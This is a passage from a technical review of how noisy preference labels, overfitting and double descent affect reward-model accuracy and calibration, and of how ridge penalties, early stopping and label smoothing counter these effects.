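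For example, suppose the signal strength is 2 and the model includes every relevant feature. The best possible rule gets 22% of new labels wrong. At p/n = 0.34, the logistic threshold, a model trained with logistic loss gets 34% wrong and a model trained with squared loss gets 31% wrong. At p/n = 1, the logistic model gets just under 40% wrong and the squared-loss model 50%. When judged by the true scores instead of the noisy labels, the logistic model at its threshold ranks 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 100% for perfect weights and 50% for guessing.

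Like the first table for least squares, this example holds the total signal fixed as p grows, so the logistic error is higher at p = n than at the logistic threshold. Deng and colleagues instead let larger models use more of the relevant features, and the error then follows the double descent curve. Beyond the threshold, the error keeps falling if every feature contributes equally, but it can eventually rise again if later features contribute less and less. Simulations averaged over 500 random datasets match the calculated curves.

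Kini and Thrampoulidis compared these curves with the ones for squared loss. Below the logistic threshold, the two losses give almost the same test error. Near p = n, the squared-loss curve has a sharp spike, while the logistic curve changes much more gently with model size, even around its own threshold. In their examples with more features than training examples, logistic loss always did better. But when most of the signal was in the first few features, the best squared-loss model overall beat the best logistic one.

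The pattern also holds for nonlinear features. Gerace et al. (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, studied classifiers that pass their inputs through a fixed random layer. With a very weak penalty on the weights, the logistic-loss peak occurred where the data became separable, and the squared-loss peak occurred at p = n. Logistic loss had the lower error except in a small region around its own peak. The labels contained no noise, so the peak must have come from the parts of the true rule that the features could not express. The formulas were derived with a statistical physics method that is not fully rigorous, but they closely match simulations.

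For a linear head with signal strength within the table's range, an experimenter who expects the reward model's peak at p = n would therefore look at models two to five times too large.

### Test loss and calibration

Classification error cannot exceed 100%, and doubling all the weights does not change it. The average logistic loss on new pairs has no upper limit and depends strongly on the size of the weights.

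This example assumes, for simplicity, that a reward model gives every pair a score gap of the same size and agrees with 65% of new labels. A gap of 0.62, which corresponds to 65% confidence, minimizes the average test loss at 0.65. If further training widens the gap, accuracy stays at 65%, but the loss rises to 1.76 at a gap of 5, where confidence is 99.3%, and to 3.50 at a gap of 10. A model that always gave both responses equal scores would have a loss of 0.69.

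Separable data cause this stretching. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses logistic regression on noisy labels with more effective features than examples. It proves that the test loss of gradient descent goes to infinity as training continues, because the weights grow without limit while their direction settles. If the model ranks a fixed share of new pairs against their labels, the loss on those pairs grows in proportion to the size of the weights.

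For linear models trained to convergence, the test loss therefore has no second descent. It is infinite at every size above the separability threshold, even where the classification error has fallen again. The test loss can fall again as model size grows only if something keeps the weights finite, such as a weight penalty or a limit on training time.

The weights grow slowly, though, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the gap on a fitted pair widens. The gap therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a single pair whose feature vectors differ by a vector of length 1, gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches a gap of about 7 after a thousand steps and 14 after a million. Where the theory predicts infinite loss, the loss in practice is several times too high, which is still a serious error for a model that is supposed to output probabilities.

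Calibration fails along with the loss. A reward model is well calibrated if people prefer A in about 70% of the cases where it gives A a probability of 70%. Wu and colleagues measure calibration error as the average squared difference between the model's probability and the true one. They prove that this error stays above a positive bound when the weights diverge, because every predicted probability goes to 0 or 1 while the true probabilities lie in between. In the example with a signal strength of 2, a model just past the threshold has a calibration error of 0.19, whereas answering "50%" every time would give 0.10. Even weights that point in exactly the right direction give an error of 0.07 if they are infinitely large.

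Fitting every noisy label can hurt classification too. Wu and colleagues studied a class of noisy problems with many more features than examples, where only a few of the features matter. They showed that any linear rule that fits all the labels in these problems needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best possible classification error. This does not contradict the results on benign overfitting, which rely on other assumptions about the features.

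Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, studied random-features classifiers and found that calibration follows a curve resembling double descent as model size grows, even with an optimally chosen penalty. They also found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, so the best penalty for one may not be the best for the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, and the theory supports measuring these separately.

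The effect of oversized score gaps depends on how a developer uses the scores. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses gives the same result if every score is ten times larger, but reinforcement learning does not. When using reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original language model. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a formula for the best policy under such a penalty. The policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(λ × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger λ means a weaker penalty, so making all scores ten times larger has the same effect as making the penalty ten times weaker. A developer could correct this by adjusting the penalty, provided that training has stretched all the scores equally.

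### A response compared only once

Uneven stretching is harder to correct, and it can happen far below the separability threshold. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three responses, which they call arms. The true scores are 1 for the first arm and 0 for the other two. The dataset compares arms 1 and 2 a thousand times, but arms 1 and 3 only once. The reward model is a table with one adjustable score per arm.

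Arm 1 should win each comparison with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. Over a thousand comparisons, it beats arm 2 about 731 times and loses about 269 times. These contradictory labels keep the fitted gap close to its true value of 1, because a wider gap would increase the logistic loss on the comparisons that arm 1 loses by more than it would reduce it on those that arm 1 wins.

Arms 1 and 3 are compared only once, and the loss on that label keeps falling as the fitted gap between their scores grows in the winner's favour, so the best fit is an infinite gap. If arm 3 wins, which happens with probability 0.27, the reward model scores it infinitely higher than arm 1. A policy that maximises the score then always picks arm 3, even though its true score is 0 and arm 1's is 1.

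This quickly becomes less likely with more comparisons of arm 3. After three comparisons, the chance that arm 3 has won all of them is about 2%, and there is a 59% chance of mixed results, which make the fitted gap finite. More comparisons between arms 1 and 2 do not help.

This failure can occur without a peak in model size. With one score fixed at zero, the model has two free parameters for 1,001 labels, a ratio of 0.002. The thousand comparisons between arms 1 and 2 are far from separable, but only one label involves arm 3, so moving that arm's score further in the direction that fits the label always improves the overall fit. Candès and Sur call this quasi-complete separation and cite a theorem by Albert and Anderson that it rules out a finite best fit, just as complete separation does. If the data cover part of the problem thinly, a model can fit some labels with infinite confidence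 even when it is much smaller than the separability threshold, the size at which it can fit all of them.

Zhu and colleagues generalized the example, proving that for any dataset size n above 500, there is a three-arm problem where, with probability at least 0.09, the fully fitted model's expected test loss exceeds the best possible loss by more than any chosen amount. In their construction, each comparison involves arm 3 with probability 1/n. The chance of exactly one such comparison is at least 0.36, and the chance that arm 3 wins it is at least 0.26. Multiplying these bounds gives just over 0.09.

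An ordinary test set could easily fail to reveal the problem. If training stops when the wrong gap has reached 10, the average loss on new comparisons between arms 1 and 3 is 7.3 instead of 0.58. But only about one in a thousand test pairs compares these two arms, so the average test loss rises by less than 0.01. A policy that searches for the highest score, however, would find arm 3 immediately.

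Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, has a similar problem. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out that if one response always wins, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite reward gap, and the ideal policy gives the losing response zero probability however strong the penalty for departing from the original model. With finite data, some of the policies that minimise the training loss put nearly all their probability on responses that never appear in the training set.

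The three-armed example exaggerates the danger for real reward models, because each arm has a separate score. In a neural network, a rarely compared response shares features with thousands of others, and their labels limit how far its score can move. But many real datasets have only one label per pair, fewer than in the example. How well the features connect these pairs probably matters more than the number of labels. If so, thin coverage is a problem for unusual responses, whose features seldom occur elsewhere in the data.

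### Soft labels as a remedy

One simple fix is to train very briefly. Zhu and colleagues show that if all scores start equal, a single step of gradient descent moves each arm's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Suppose arm 3 won its only comparison. Wins minus losses is then typically +461 for arm 1, +1 for arm 3 and −462 for arm 2. The ranking correctly puts arm 1 first, because one comparison cannot move a score far. But the scores are poor, because arms 2 and 3 end up far apart even though they are equally good.

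Their own method, iterative data smoothing, allows longer training by changing the labels along the way. A label starts at 1 for the recorded preference. After each epoch, the method moves it towards the reward model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × model's current probability for the recorded preference

Suppose β = 0.7, the value in their language-model experiments, and the model gives the recorded preference a probability of only 0.3 after the first epoch. The label falls from 1 to 0.51, so in the next epoch it pushes the model towards an almost even split. If the probability had been 0.9, the label would have fallen only to 0.93. A label that contradicts what the model has learned from other pairs therefore loses most of its influence before the model can memorise it.

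The method handles rare comparisons by relying on their scores changing more slowly than those of frequent ones. When a dataset compares two arms many times, each epoch changes their scores a lot, and the gap between them reaches roughly the right value while the labels are still close to their original values. When it compares them only once, the scores barely change in the first epochs. The model's probability stays near one half, the label moves towards one half as well, and training stops pushing the gap towards infinity.

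Zhu and colleagues first tested this on simulated problems with 10 and 20 arms and only 60 comparisons. The test loss eventually rose with ordinary training and with an existing method that subtracts a margin of uncertainty from each arm's score. With iterative data smoothing, it kept falling until it converged. They ran this experiment with a single random seed, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how reliably the method works.

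They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the HH-RLHF comparisons. So that the correct scores would be known, they replaced the human labels with labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry probabilities of a separate 6-billion-parameter reward model. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the test loss with smoothed labels continued to fall. Policies optimised against the reward models trained on smoothed labels also avoided the overoptimisation seen with the ordinary reward models. On a second dataset, which contained summaries, ordinary training reduced test accuracy less, but the two methods still produced policies that differed significantly in quality.

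Part of the stability may also come from a form of early stopping. At the end of each epoch, the researchers went back to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, because a bad round of label updates could otherwise damage the model.

The method also has a theoretical weakness. If training continues forever, the scores and labels can both stop changing only when every arm has the same score and every label is one half. It therefore works only while the labels change slowly enough for well-covered gaps to reach their true values first, so developers have to choose β and the length of training accordingly. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version that can settle at the true scores, but in preliminary experiments it performed worse than the first and also overfitted.

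## Theory of ridge penalties and early stopping

In the theory of linear models, wrong labels harm the model mainly by making its weights grow too large, under both squared and logistic loss. A ridge penalty limits this growth by adding a term to the loss that increases with the size of the weights. Early stopping limits it by ending training before the weights have moved far. In least squares, the two methods have almost the same effect, and either can remove the peak in test error if it is well tuned.

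### What a penalty does to a small singular value

Ridge regression minimises the average squared error on the training labels plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Write v for the squared singular value of a direction divided by n, which measures how much the training inputs vary along it. Ridge regression keeps only this share of the weight that ordinary least squares would fit there:

v / (v + λ)

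In the earlier one-weight example, an input of 0.1 turned a label error of 0.5 into a weight error of 5. Here v is 0.01, so a penalty of 0.25 shrinks the fitted weight to 3.8% of its unpenalized value and cuts that error to 0.19. The model also loses 96% of the true weight, because the penalty shrinks signal and noise by the same factor. If the input is 1, the model keeps 80% of both. The penalty therefore shrinks the fit most in directions where the training data contain little information.

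### The best penalty removes the peak

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proved that a well-tuned ridge penalty removes the peak in test error in isotropic linear regression, where the inputs vary equally in all directions. With normally distributed inputs and the best penalty, adding a training example never raises the expected test error. The result holds for any true weights, noise level, number of features and dataset size.

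The best penalty is λ = s²g/r², where s² is the noise variance, r² the squared length of the true weights and g = p/n. With this penalty, the expected squared error along one direction is

s² / (n(v + λ))

Without a penalty, the error in each direction is s²/(nv), which grows without limit as v approaches zero. With the best penalty λ, it is at most r²/p, so the total over all p directions never exceeds r², the error of a model that always predicts zero. An extra example cannot increase the error in any direction, because it cannot make any singular value smaller and the product nλ equals s²p/r², which does not depend on the number of examples.

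Hastie and colleagues derived the error for large datasets at any penalty. With r² = 1 and s² = 0.25, as in the earlier ridgeless example, their formula gives:

| g = p/n | Best λ | Risk with no penalty | Risk with λ = 0.01 | Risk with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.25 | infinite | 1.18 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

A penalty of 0.01 makes the error at p = n finite, but the peak remains, and the model does worse than one that always predicts zero. Tuning does not have to be exact, though. A penalty of 0.1 at every size gives errors of 0.18, 0.44 and 0.69, with no peak. At p = n, a penalty ten times too small gives an error of 0.75, and one ten times too large gives 0.63. Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that if the penalty added to the total training error stays fixed at or above its best value, extra examples never make the model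 worse.

### Larger models are not always better

The theorem also covers model size if each model is trained on a random projection of the same high-dimensional input. This is a stronger assumption, and it makes every added feature equally useful on average. Under this assumption, a larger model with the best penalty never has a higher expected error than a smaller one with its best penalty.

This can fail if the later features are less useful. The table below gives the risk with the best penalty at each size, with r² = 1 and s² = 0.25. The middle column is for 3n equally useful features in total. The last column is for the earlier example in which the omitted share of the signal falls as 1/(1 + g)².

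| g = p/n | Equally useful features | Later features less useful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

In the last column, the best size is close to p = n, where the unpenalised model performs worst. Hastie and colleagues point out this reversal. A developer who compares reward models of different sizes without a penalty could therefore reject the size that would perform best with a penalty.

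### Uneven inputs and uneven noise

The features of a language model vary far more in some directions than in others. Nakkiran and colleagues could not prove their theorem for such anisotropic inputs, but conjectured that the best penalty still makes error fall steadily with more data. In one simulation, 15 of 30 directions had ten times the variance of the rest. Without a penalty, the error peaked twice, at about 15 and 30 examples, and the best penalty removed both peaks. The best penalty depended on the number of examples, unlike in the isotropic case.

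*Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) proves a large-sample version of the conjecture, under assumptions that keep the problem comparably hard as p/n changes, but leaves the finite-sample claim open. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) finds the same pattern for the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights. The lasso's error rises steadily with p/n under the best penalty, but may not under a fixed one.

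When some labels are much noisier than others, more data can increase the error even with the best ridge penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed an example with two features. In 98% of examples, only the first feature is present and the label is always 1. In the other 2%, only the second is present and the label is 20 or −20 at random. Going from one training example to two raises the excess error from about 0.16 to 0.18, because a single penalty has to suit both a clean direction and a very noisy one. The problem is small and artificial, but preference data also have uneven noise, since labels are much noisier for close comparisons than for clear ones.

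The best ridge penalty can also be almost zero, even when the labels are noisy. Hastie and colleagues found this in a model where many features are noisy measurements of a few hidden factors. When there are far more features than examples, the measurement noise acts like a ridge penalty, so an explicit one adds nothing.

### Stopping at time t

Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero learns each direction at a speed proportional to v. If t is the number of steps multiplied by a small step size, the model has by then learned this share of the least-squares fit along a direction:

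1 − e^(−tv)

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared gradient flow stopped at time t with ridge regression at λ = 1/t. Both methods keep nearly all of the least-squares solution along eigenvectors of the sample covariance whose eigenvalue v is well above 1/t, and very little of it where v is well below 1/t.

Suppose there are 100 examples with noise variance 0.25, one strong direction with v = 1 and one weak direction with v = 0.01. The true weight is 0.2 in each direction. If the model is fitted fully, label noise causes a typical weight error of 0.05 in the strong direction and 0.5 in the weak one.

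| Training time t | Strong direction learned | Weak direction learned | Total squared weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.080 |
| 3 | 95% | 3% | 0.040 |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 0.038 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.108 |
| no limit | 100% | 100% | 0.253 |

By t = 10, the model has learned the strong direction, where the signal is four times the noise. After that, it mostly fits noise in the weak direction. Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 gives almost the same result as stopping at t = 10, keeping 91% of the strong direction and 9% of the weak one.

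Ali and colleagues proved that the expected squared weight error of training stopped at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t, for every t and any set of training inputs. The same bound holds for prediction error on new inputs, averaged over randomly drawn true weights. When both methods are optimally tuned, the risk of early stopping is at most 1.22 times that of ridge regression. In the running example at p = n, the best stopping time therefore gives a risk below 0.48, while training to convergence gives infinite risk. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the optimal risks of the two methods differed by only 0.4%.

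These bounds apply to least squares, and Ali and colleagues left logistic regression to later work. But with any positive ridge penalty, the pairwise logistic loss reaches its minimum at finite scores. For a single pair whose feature vectors are a distance of 1 apart, the penalized loss is lowest at a score gap of about 2.8 with a penalty of 0.01, and about 6.6 with a penalty of 0.0001. A very small penalty therefore keeps scores finite but can leave the model 99.9% confident in a label that may be wrong.

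In practice, a reward model starts training from the weights of a pretrained language model. Ordinary weight decay shrinks these weights towards zero, while early stopping keeps them near their starting values. Early stopping is therefore closer to a penalty on the distance from those starting values than to ordinary weight decay.

### When early stopping ignores wrong labels

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves the claim in its title for neural networks with one hidden layer. The theorem assumes that the inputs form tight, well-separated clusters, that all inputs in a cluster have the same correct label, and that a fraction of the labels in each cluster are then corrupted. With two classes labelled −1 and +1, the theorem allows up to a quarter of the labels to be wrong.

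After a number of steps at most proportional to the number of clusters, a wide enough network predicts the correct label for every training input, including mislabeled ones, and for any new input that falls inside a cluster. The required width depends on the number of clusters, not on the number of examples.

Fast and slow directions again provide the explanation. Fitting correct labels shifts the outputs for a whole cluster together, which takes only a small change in the weights. To fit a wrong label, the network must give very different outputs to two nearly identical inputs. Li and colleagues proved that the distance the weights must then move is inversely proportional to the distance between the inputs. In a simulation with two clusters of 200 points and about 15% of labels flipped, the network classified well after a few iterations, and wrong labels still had clearly higher losses than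 correct ones after 80 iterations. After 4,500 iterations, the two groups of losses overlapped because the network had also fitted the wrong labels.

Agreement figures imply a noise rate of at most about a quarter for preference data, so the theorem's tolerance is in a useful range. Its assumption that the data form clusters is a bigger obstacle. When two responses are about equally good, there is no correct label to infer from neighbouring examples, and an unusual response may have no neighbours. The theorem also applies only to training with squared loss in which the weights stay close to their random starting point, so it doesn't cover training that changes the features substantially.

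### When stopping comes too soon

Early stopping is a mistake if the model learns the noisy directions faster than the useful ones. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson and Lee, 2021) presents a solvable linear model of this case, in which label noise affects only the directions with above-average variance. The test error can then fall, rise as the model fits the noise, and fall again as it learns the slower, clean directions.

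A version with two directions shows the mechanism. Each direction has a signal worth 1 unit of squared error, so the error starts at 2. The model learns the first direction 100 times faster than the second, and only the first contains noise. Let N be the error this noise causes once the model has fitted it completely.

If the noise level N is 1, the error falls to 1.49, climbs to 1.89 and then falls to 1, so a developer who stops at the first rise misses the better model. If N is 3, the error falls to 1.74, climbs to 3.87 and then falls only to 3, so stopping at the first rise gives the better model. If N is below about 0.2, the error never rises. Early stopping therefore fails only between two critical noise levels, which are about 0.2 and 1.6 in this example.

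Stephenson and Lee found the same two thresholds in their full model, where the second descent appears only when the numbers of features and examples are similar. In their image classifiers, early stopping failed when roughly 2.5% to 7.5% of the labels were wrong. Preference data are probably noisier than that, which would favour early stopping. However, the thresholds depend on the model and the data, and nobody has derived them for the pairwise logistic loss.

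Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, concluded that a second descent over training time can occur whether a model has fewer or more parameters than examples. It is therefore not evidence that the model has crossed the interpolation threshold. The second descent can arise because different features reach their best stopping points at different times, and using separate learning rates to align those points can remove it.

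### Guarantees for preference optimisation

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies preference pairs directly. Its theory covers direct preference optimisation and two variants. All three methods define an implicit score for each response, based on how much more likely training has made it. Direct preference optimisation minimises the pairwise logistic loss on those scores, and the variants use a squared or hinge loss instead.

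The theorem assumes that the model represents each prompt as a point on a sphere and the points form two clusters. People prefer one response for prompts in the first cluster and the other response for prompts in the second. Noise flips each label independently with probability ε. A second version instead assumes that labels follow Bradley–Terry probabilities, so prompts near the boundary between the clusters have noisier labels.

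If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the model's error on clean preferences stays exponentially small in the number of embedding dimensions, as long as ε is below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly as √(log N / N), where N is now the number of examples. The error stays small because, at the start of training, the model moves along the difference between the average points of the two label groups. Random flips multiply the length of this difference by 1 − 2ε but barely change its direction. At ε = 0.25, the difference is half as long, and the model still separates the clusters in the right place.

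Label noise makes data less valuable. When the clusters are loose, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the fraction of flipped labels. At that rate, going from 10% to 25% flipped labels takes about 2.6 times as much data, and going from 10% to 40% takes 16 times as much.

The guarantee holds only for a limited training time, which keeps the decision boundary close to its initial direction. Im and Li present this as a match for real fine-tuning, which also stops after a finite number of steps. But for the logistic loss, their formulas keep every score gap below about 0.01, so the model's probabilities stay very close to 50%. The theorem therefore applies to the very start of training and does not cover what happens as a model begins to fit individual labels.

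The other conditions are just as demanding. The cluster centres must be at least 157 degrees apart, and another condition links this angle to the number of examples. Together, these two conditions require more than 26 billion examples. This requirement is probably a side effect of the proof technique, because simulations with 200 to 2,000 examples show the predicted pattern, in which accuracy falls slowly at low noise rates and then almost linearly towards 50%.

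Im and Li also fine-tuned all the weights of Llama language models for two epochs on statements about AI behaviour. Accuracy held up better under noise when the model's embeddings separated the two groups of statements more clearly. The 3-billion-parameter model had the weakest separation and was the least robust, while an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did best. Larger models may therefore be more robust because they have better features. The theory cannot capture this effect because its proof follows only the final layer and holds the features fixed.

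### Tuning on noisy held-out labels

All the results about the best penalty or stopping time assume that someone can find it. In practice, developers choose the setting that does best on held-out data, whose labels are as noisy as the training labels.

Noisy held-out labels do not prevent choosing a good ridge penalty for isotropic least squares in large datasets. Hastie and colleagues proved that the penalty chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each label from a model trained on all the others, gives the same limiting error as the best penalty. Label noise adds its variance, s², to the measured error of every candidate penalty, so it does not change their ranking.

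Uniformly random flips also preserve the ranking of reward models by expected accuracy, but flipping 25% of the labels halves the differences in accuracy, so a true gap of two percentage points appears as one. On 2,000 held-out pairs, each accuracy measurement has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the better model could easily score lower.

Tuning on held-out loss has a different bias, towards scores calibrated to the noisy labels. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the loss is lowest when the model gives a probability of 75% even to a preference that everyone shares, so tuning favours score gaps of at most about 1.1. This change of scale matters for reinforcement learning but not for ranking.

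When the noise rate varies between pairs, accuracy on noisy held-out labels can rank the candidate settings in the wrong order. A difference in accuracy on pairs with 40% wrong labels counts only a fifth as much as the same difference on clean pairs, so tuning favours settings that suit the clean pairs. If annotators share a habit, such as preferring long answers regardless of quality, it affects both the training and held-out labels, so a longer training run that learns the habit better will look like an improvement.

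## Experiments on deep networks trained with corrupted labels

The formulas for linear models do not cover deep networks, which learn their own features, so researchers have instead trained networks of many sizes on deliberately corrupted labels. Most of this work uses image classifiers, because researchers know the correct labels and can use them to score a network trained on wrong ones.

### A plateau becomes a peak

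In the original experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks, a standard type of image classifier with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10. They varied the width of all the layers together, up to the standard size. In separate runs, they gave 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label. They drew these labels only once, so the wrong labels were the same in every epoch. They trained the networks for 4,000 epochs with Adam, a common optimiser. They used data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images, but no weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

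With correct labels, test error fell as the networks got wider, levelled off around the interpolation threshold, and then fell again. When some labels were wrong, test error rose to a peak around the threshold instead of levelling off. More label noise made the peak taller and moved it towards wider networks.

Data augmentation and extra training images also moved the peak towards wider networks. Both make the training set harder to fit, as wrong labels do. The peak moved with the threshold each time, which is better evidence for the theory than a peak at one particular width, because that could have had some other cause. The peak also appeared when the researchers changed the optimiser, and in five-layer convolutional networks trained with a weight decay of 0.0005.

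The noise rates do not carry over directly to preference data. With 20% noise and ten classes, an image keeps its correct label 80% of the time and gets each wrong label about 2% of the time. A preference pair has only one possible wrong label, so it gets that label 20% of the time.

### Peaks without added noise

Some peaks in test error appeared without any corrupted labels. ResNet18s and five-layer convolutional networks both had one when trained on the original labels of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10. Nakkiran and colleagues also found peaks in transformers trained to translate German into English, using 160,000 sentence pairs, and English into French, using 200,000.

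One experiment compared translation models trained on 4,000 and 18,000 German sentences. Test loss was generally lower with the larger set, but it peaked at a larger model size, so some models did worse with 18,000 sentences than with 4,000. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the benefit of more data and the shift of the peak roughly cancelled out over a range of widths, so training on four times as many images did not reduce test error at those widths.

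Nakkiran and colleagues think label noise is only a stand-in for misspecification, a mismatch between the true rule and the rules that a model can easily represent. They imagine wrong labels generated by a fixed but extremely complicated formula. A perfect predictor could learn the formula and get every label right. These labels would be indistinguishable from random noise for a network that cannot learn the formula, so the error curve would have the same peak. This agrees with the least-squares theory, in which omitted features act as noise even when every label is correct.

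### What early stopping removes

Nakkiran and colleagues recorded test error throughout training, so they could also compare the networks at their best epochs, where most of the peaks disappeared. For the translation models, stopping at the best point gave a much lower test loss, and training on more sentences always helped. They never saw more data hurt under optimal early stopping, although they knew of no reason why it could not.

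In the one exception the researchers found, ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 with the original labels still showed double descent as model size increased, even when each network stopped at its best epoch. They did not determine why. This single case shows that early stopping does not always remove the peak, even with uncorrupted labels.

This comparison is also generous to early stopping, because it picks the best epoch using the test error itself instead of noisy held-out labels.

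The best time to stop training also depends on the size of the network. With noisy labels, small networks kept improving throughout training. In medium-sized networks that could only just fit their labels by the end, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In large networks, test error fell, rose and fell again, and in some runs with 10% noise it ended below its first minimum. Stopping when test error first rises therefore helps medium-sized networks most, but can prevent the second fall in large ones.

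### Noise raises the variance

A network's expected squared error on new examples has two parts:

expected error = bias² + variance

Training the same network on many different training sets gives many predictions for each input. The bias term is the squared error of the average prediction, and the variance is the average squared distance of the individual predictions from that average.

In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), Yang, Yu and colleagues measured bias and variance for ResNet34, a deeper relative of ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. They split the training images in half at random and trained one network on each half. The differences between the two networks' predictions gave an estimate of the variance, and subtracting it from the total error gave the bias. They repeated this with three random splits, for widths from one-eighth to four times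 the standard size.

The bias fell steadily as the networks got wider, as classical theory predicts. The variance rose to a maximum at an intermediate width and then fell, whereas classical theory predicts that it keeps rising. With correct labels, the bias was so much larger than the variance that the total error fell without a peak. Replacing some labels with random ones increased the variance enough to produce a peak in the total error. This explains why a peak often appears only with added label noise.

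Yang and colleagues proved that the same pattern occurs in a linear network with a fixed random first layer, abundant clean data and almost no ridge penalty. If w is the number of hidden units divided by the number of input dimensions, then for w below 1 the two parts are

bias² = (1 − w)² and variance = w(1 − w)

The variance peaks at w = 1/2, but the sum is 1 − w, which falls steadily as w increases. The researchers could not explain why the variance eventually falls in deep networks, but they suspect that regularisation causes it.

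The balance also depends on the loss function. When Yang and colleagues trained ResNet34s with the logarithmic loss on only 10,000 images each, variance dominated, and the test loss rose to a peak and then fell, with no initial descent. Reward models use a version of this loss.

If variance causes the peak, averaging several networks should lower it. With squared error, averaging five independent networks leaves the bias unchanged and divides the variance by five. Nakkiran and colleagues took a majority vote of five ResNet18s trained with 15% label noise, and voting helped most near the threshold. However, they redrew the label noise for each network, so the ensemble was effectively trained on five labels per image. A majority of five such labels would be wrong less than 3% of the time. For preference data, this is closer to hiring five annotators than to training five reward models on the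 same labels. Cheng and Spiegel's experiments are better evidence for training several reward models on the same labels, since averaging many plausible networks removed the pronounced peak.

### Error can rise again in very wide networks

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that when labels are very noisy, test loss can fall after the double descent peak and then rise again at the largest widths. They saw this rise, which they call the final ascent, in many of their experiments. Double descent suggests that a developer whose model is near the peak should use a much larger one, but with very noisy labels, a model that is too wide can have a higher test loss than a narrower one past the peak.

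Their theory adds label noise to the linear network with a random first layer. The number of examples per input dimension is very large, but the noise variance grows along with it, so the ratio between them, κ, stays fixed. Their formulas then amount to an average over all directions of the input of

(1 − b)² + κb², where b = s/(s + λ)

Here b is the share of the signal that the fitted model keeps along a direction, λ is the ridge penalty divided by the number of examples per input dimension, and s measures how strongly the random layer transmits that direction. The first term is the signal the model misses, and the second is the noise it fits.

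Widening the network increases s but doesn't change λ, so the penalty has less and less effect. The share b approaches 1, and the model fits nearly all of the noise. The table shows the resulting error when κ = 1. Always predicting zero would also give an error of 1.

| Width / input dimension | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
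| 2 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that stronger L2 penalties make the final rise worse. In the table, the rise is larger with a penalty of 1 than with 0.05, but only because the stronger penalty lowers the error so much at intermediate widths. A stronger penalty still gives a lower error than a weaker one at a width of 5 or 50, so weakening it to avoid the final rise would be a mistake.

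Increasing the penalty as the network gets wider works much better. If the penalty equals the width ratio in the first column, the error never rises, going from 0.66 at a ratio of 1 to 0.53 at 5 and 0.50 at 50. This fits the theorem that, under its assumptions, a larger model with the best ridge penalty is never worse than a smaller one.

Xue and colleagues also found the final rise in deep networks. They trained ResNet34s with squared loss, each on a fifth of CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels wrong. With an L2 penalty of 0.0005, the test loss followed the ordinary double descent curve. With a penalty of 0.001, the loss rose again at large widths.

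Noise that follows a pattern was more harmful than random noise. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, with logarithmic loss and a penalty of 0.0005, the final rise appeared with 30% asymmetric noise, where the wrong label depends on the image's true class, but not with 40% symmetric noise, where wrong labels are random. Annotators' mistakes are probably closer to asymmetric noise, because people share habits such as favouring longer answers.

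With 60% label noise, the final rise appeared when the researchers used a twentieth of CIFAR-10, but not when they used a fifth. Their theory explains the difference. In it, only the ratio of noise to sample size matters, so adding examples has the same effect as using cleaner labels.

Special training methods for noisy labels did not remove the final rise either. Xue and colleagues tested ELR, which keeps a network's predictions close to its earlier ones, and DivideMix, which treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled. With ELR, the test loss on the full CIFAR-10 dataset rose at large widths with only 40% symmetric noise. Without ELR, it did not rise at large widths even with 60% noise and a fifth of the data. The researchers think such methods act like very strong regularisation, which helps intermediate widths most.

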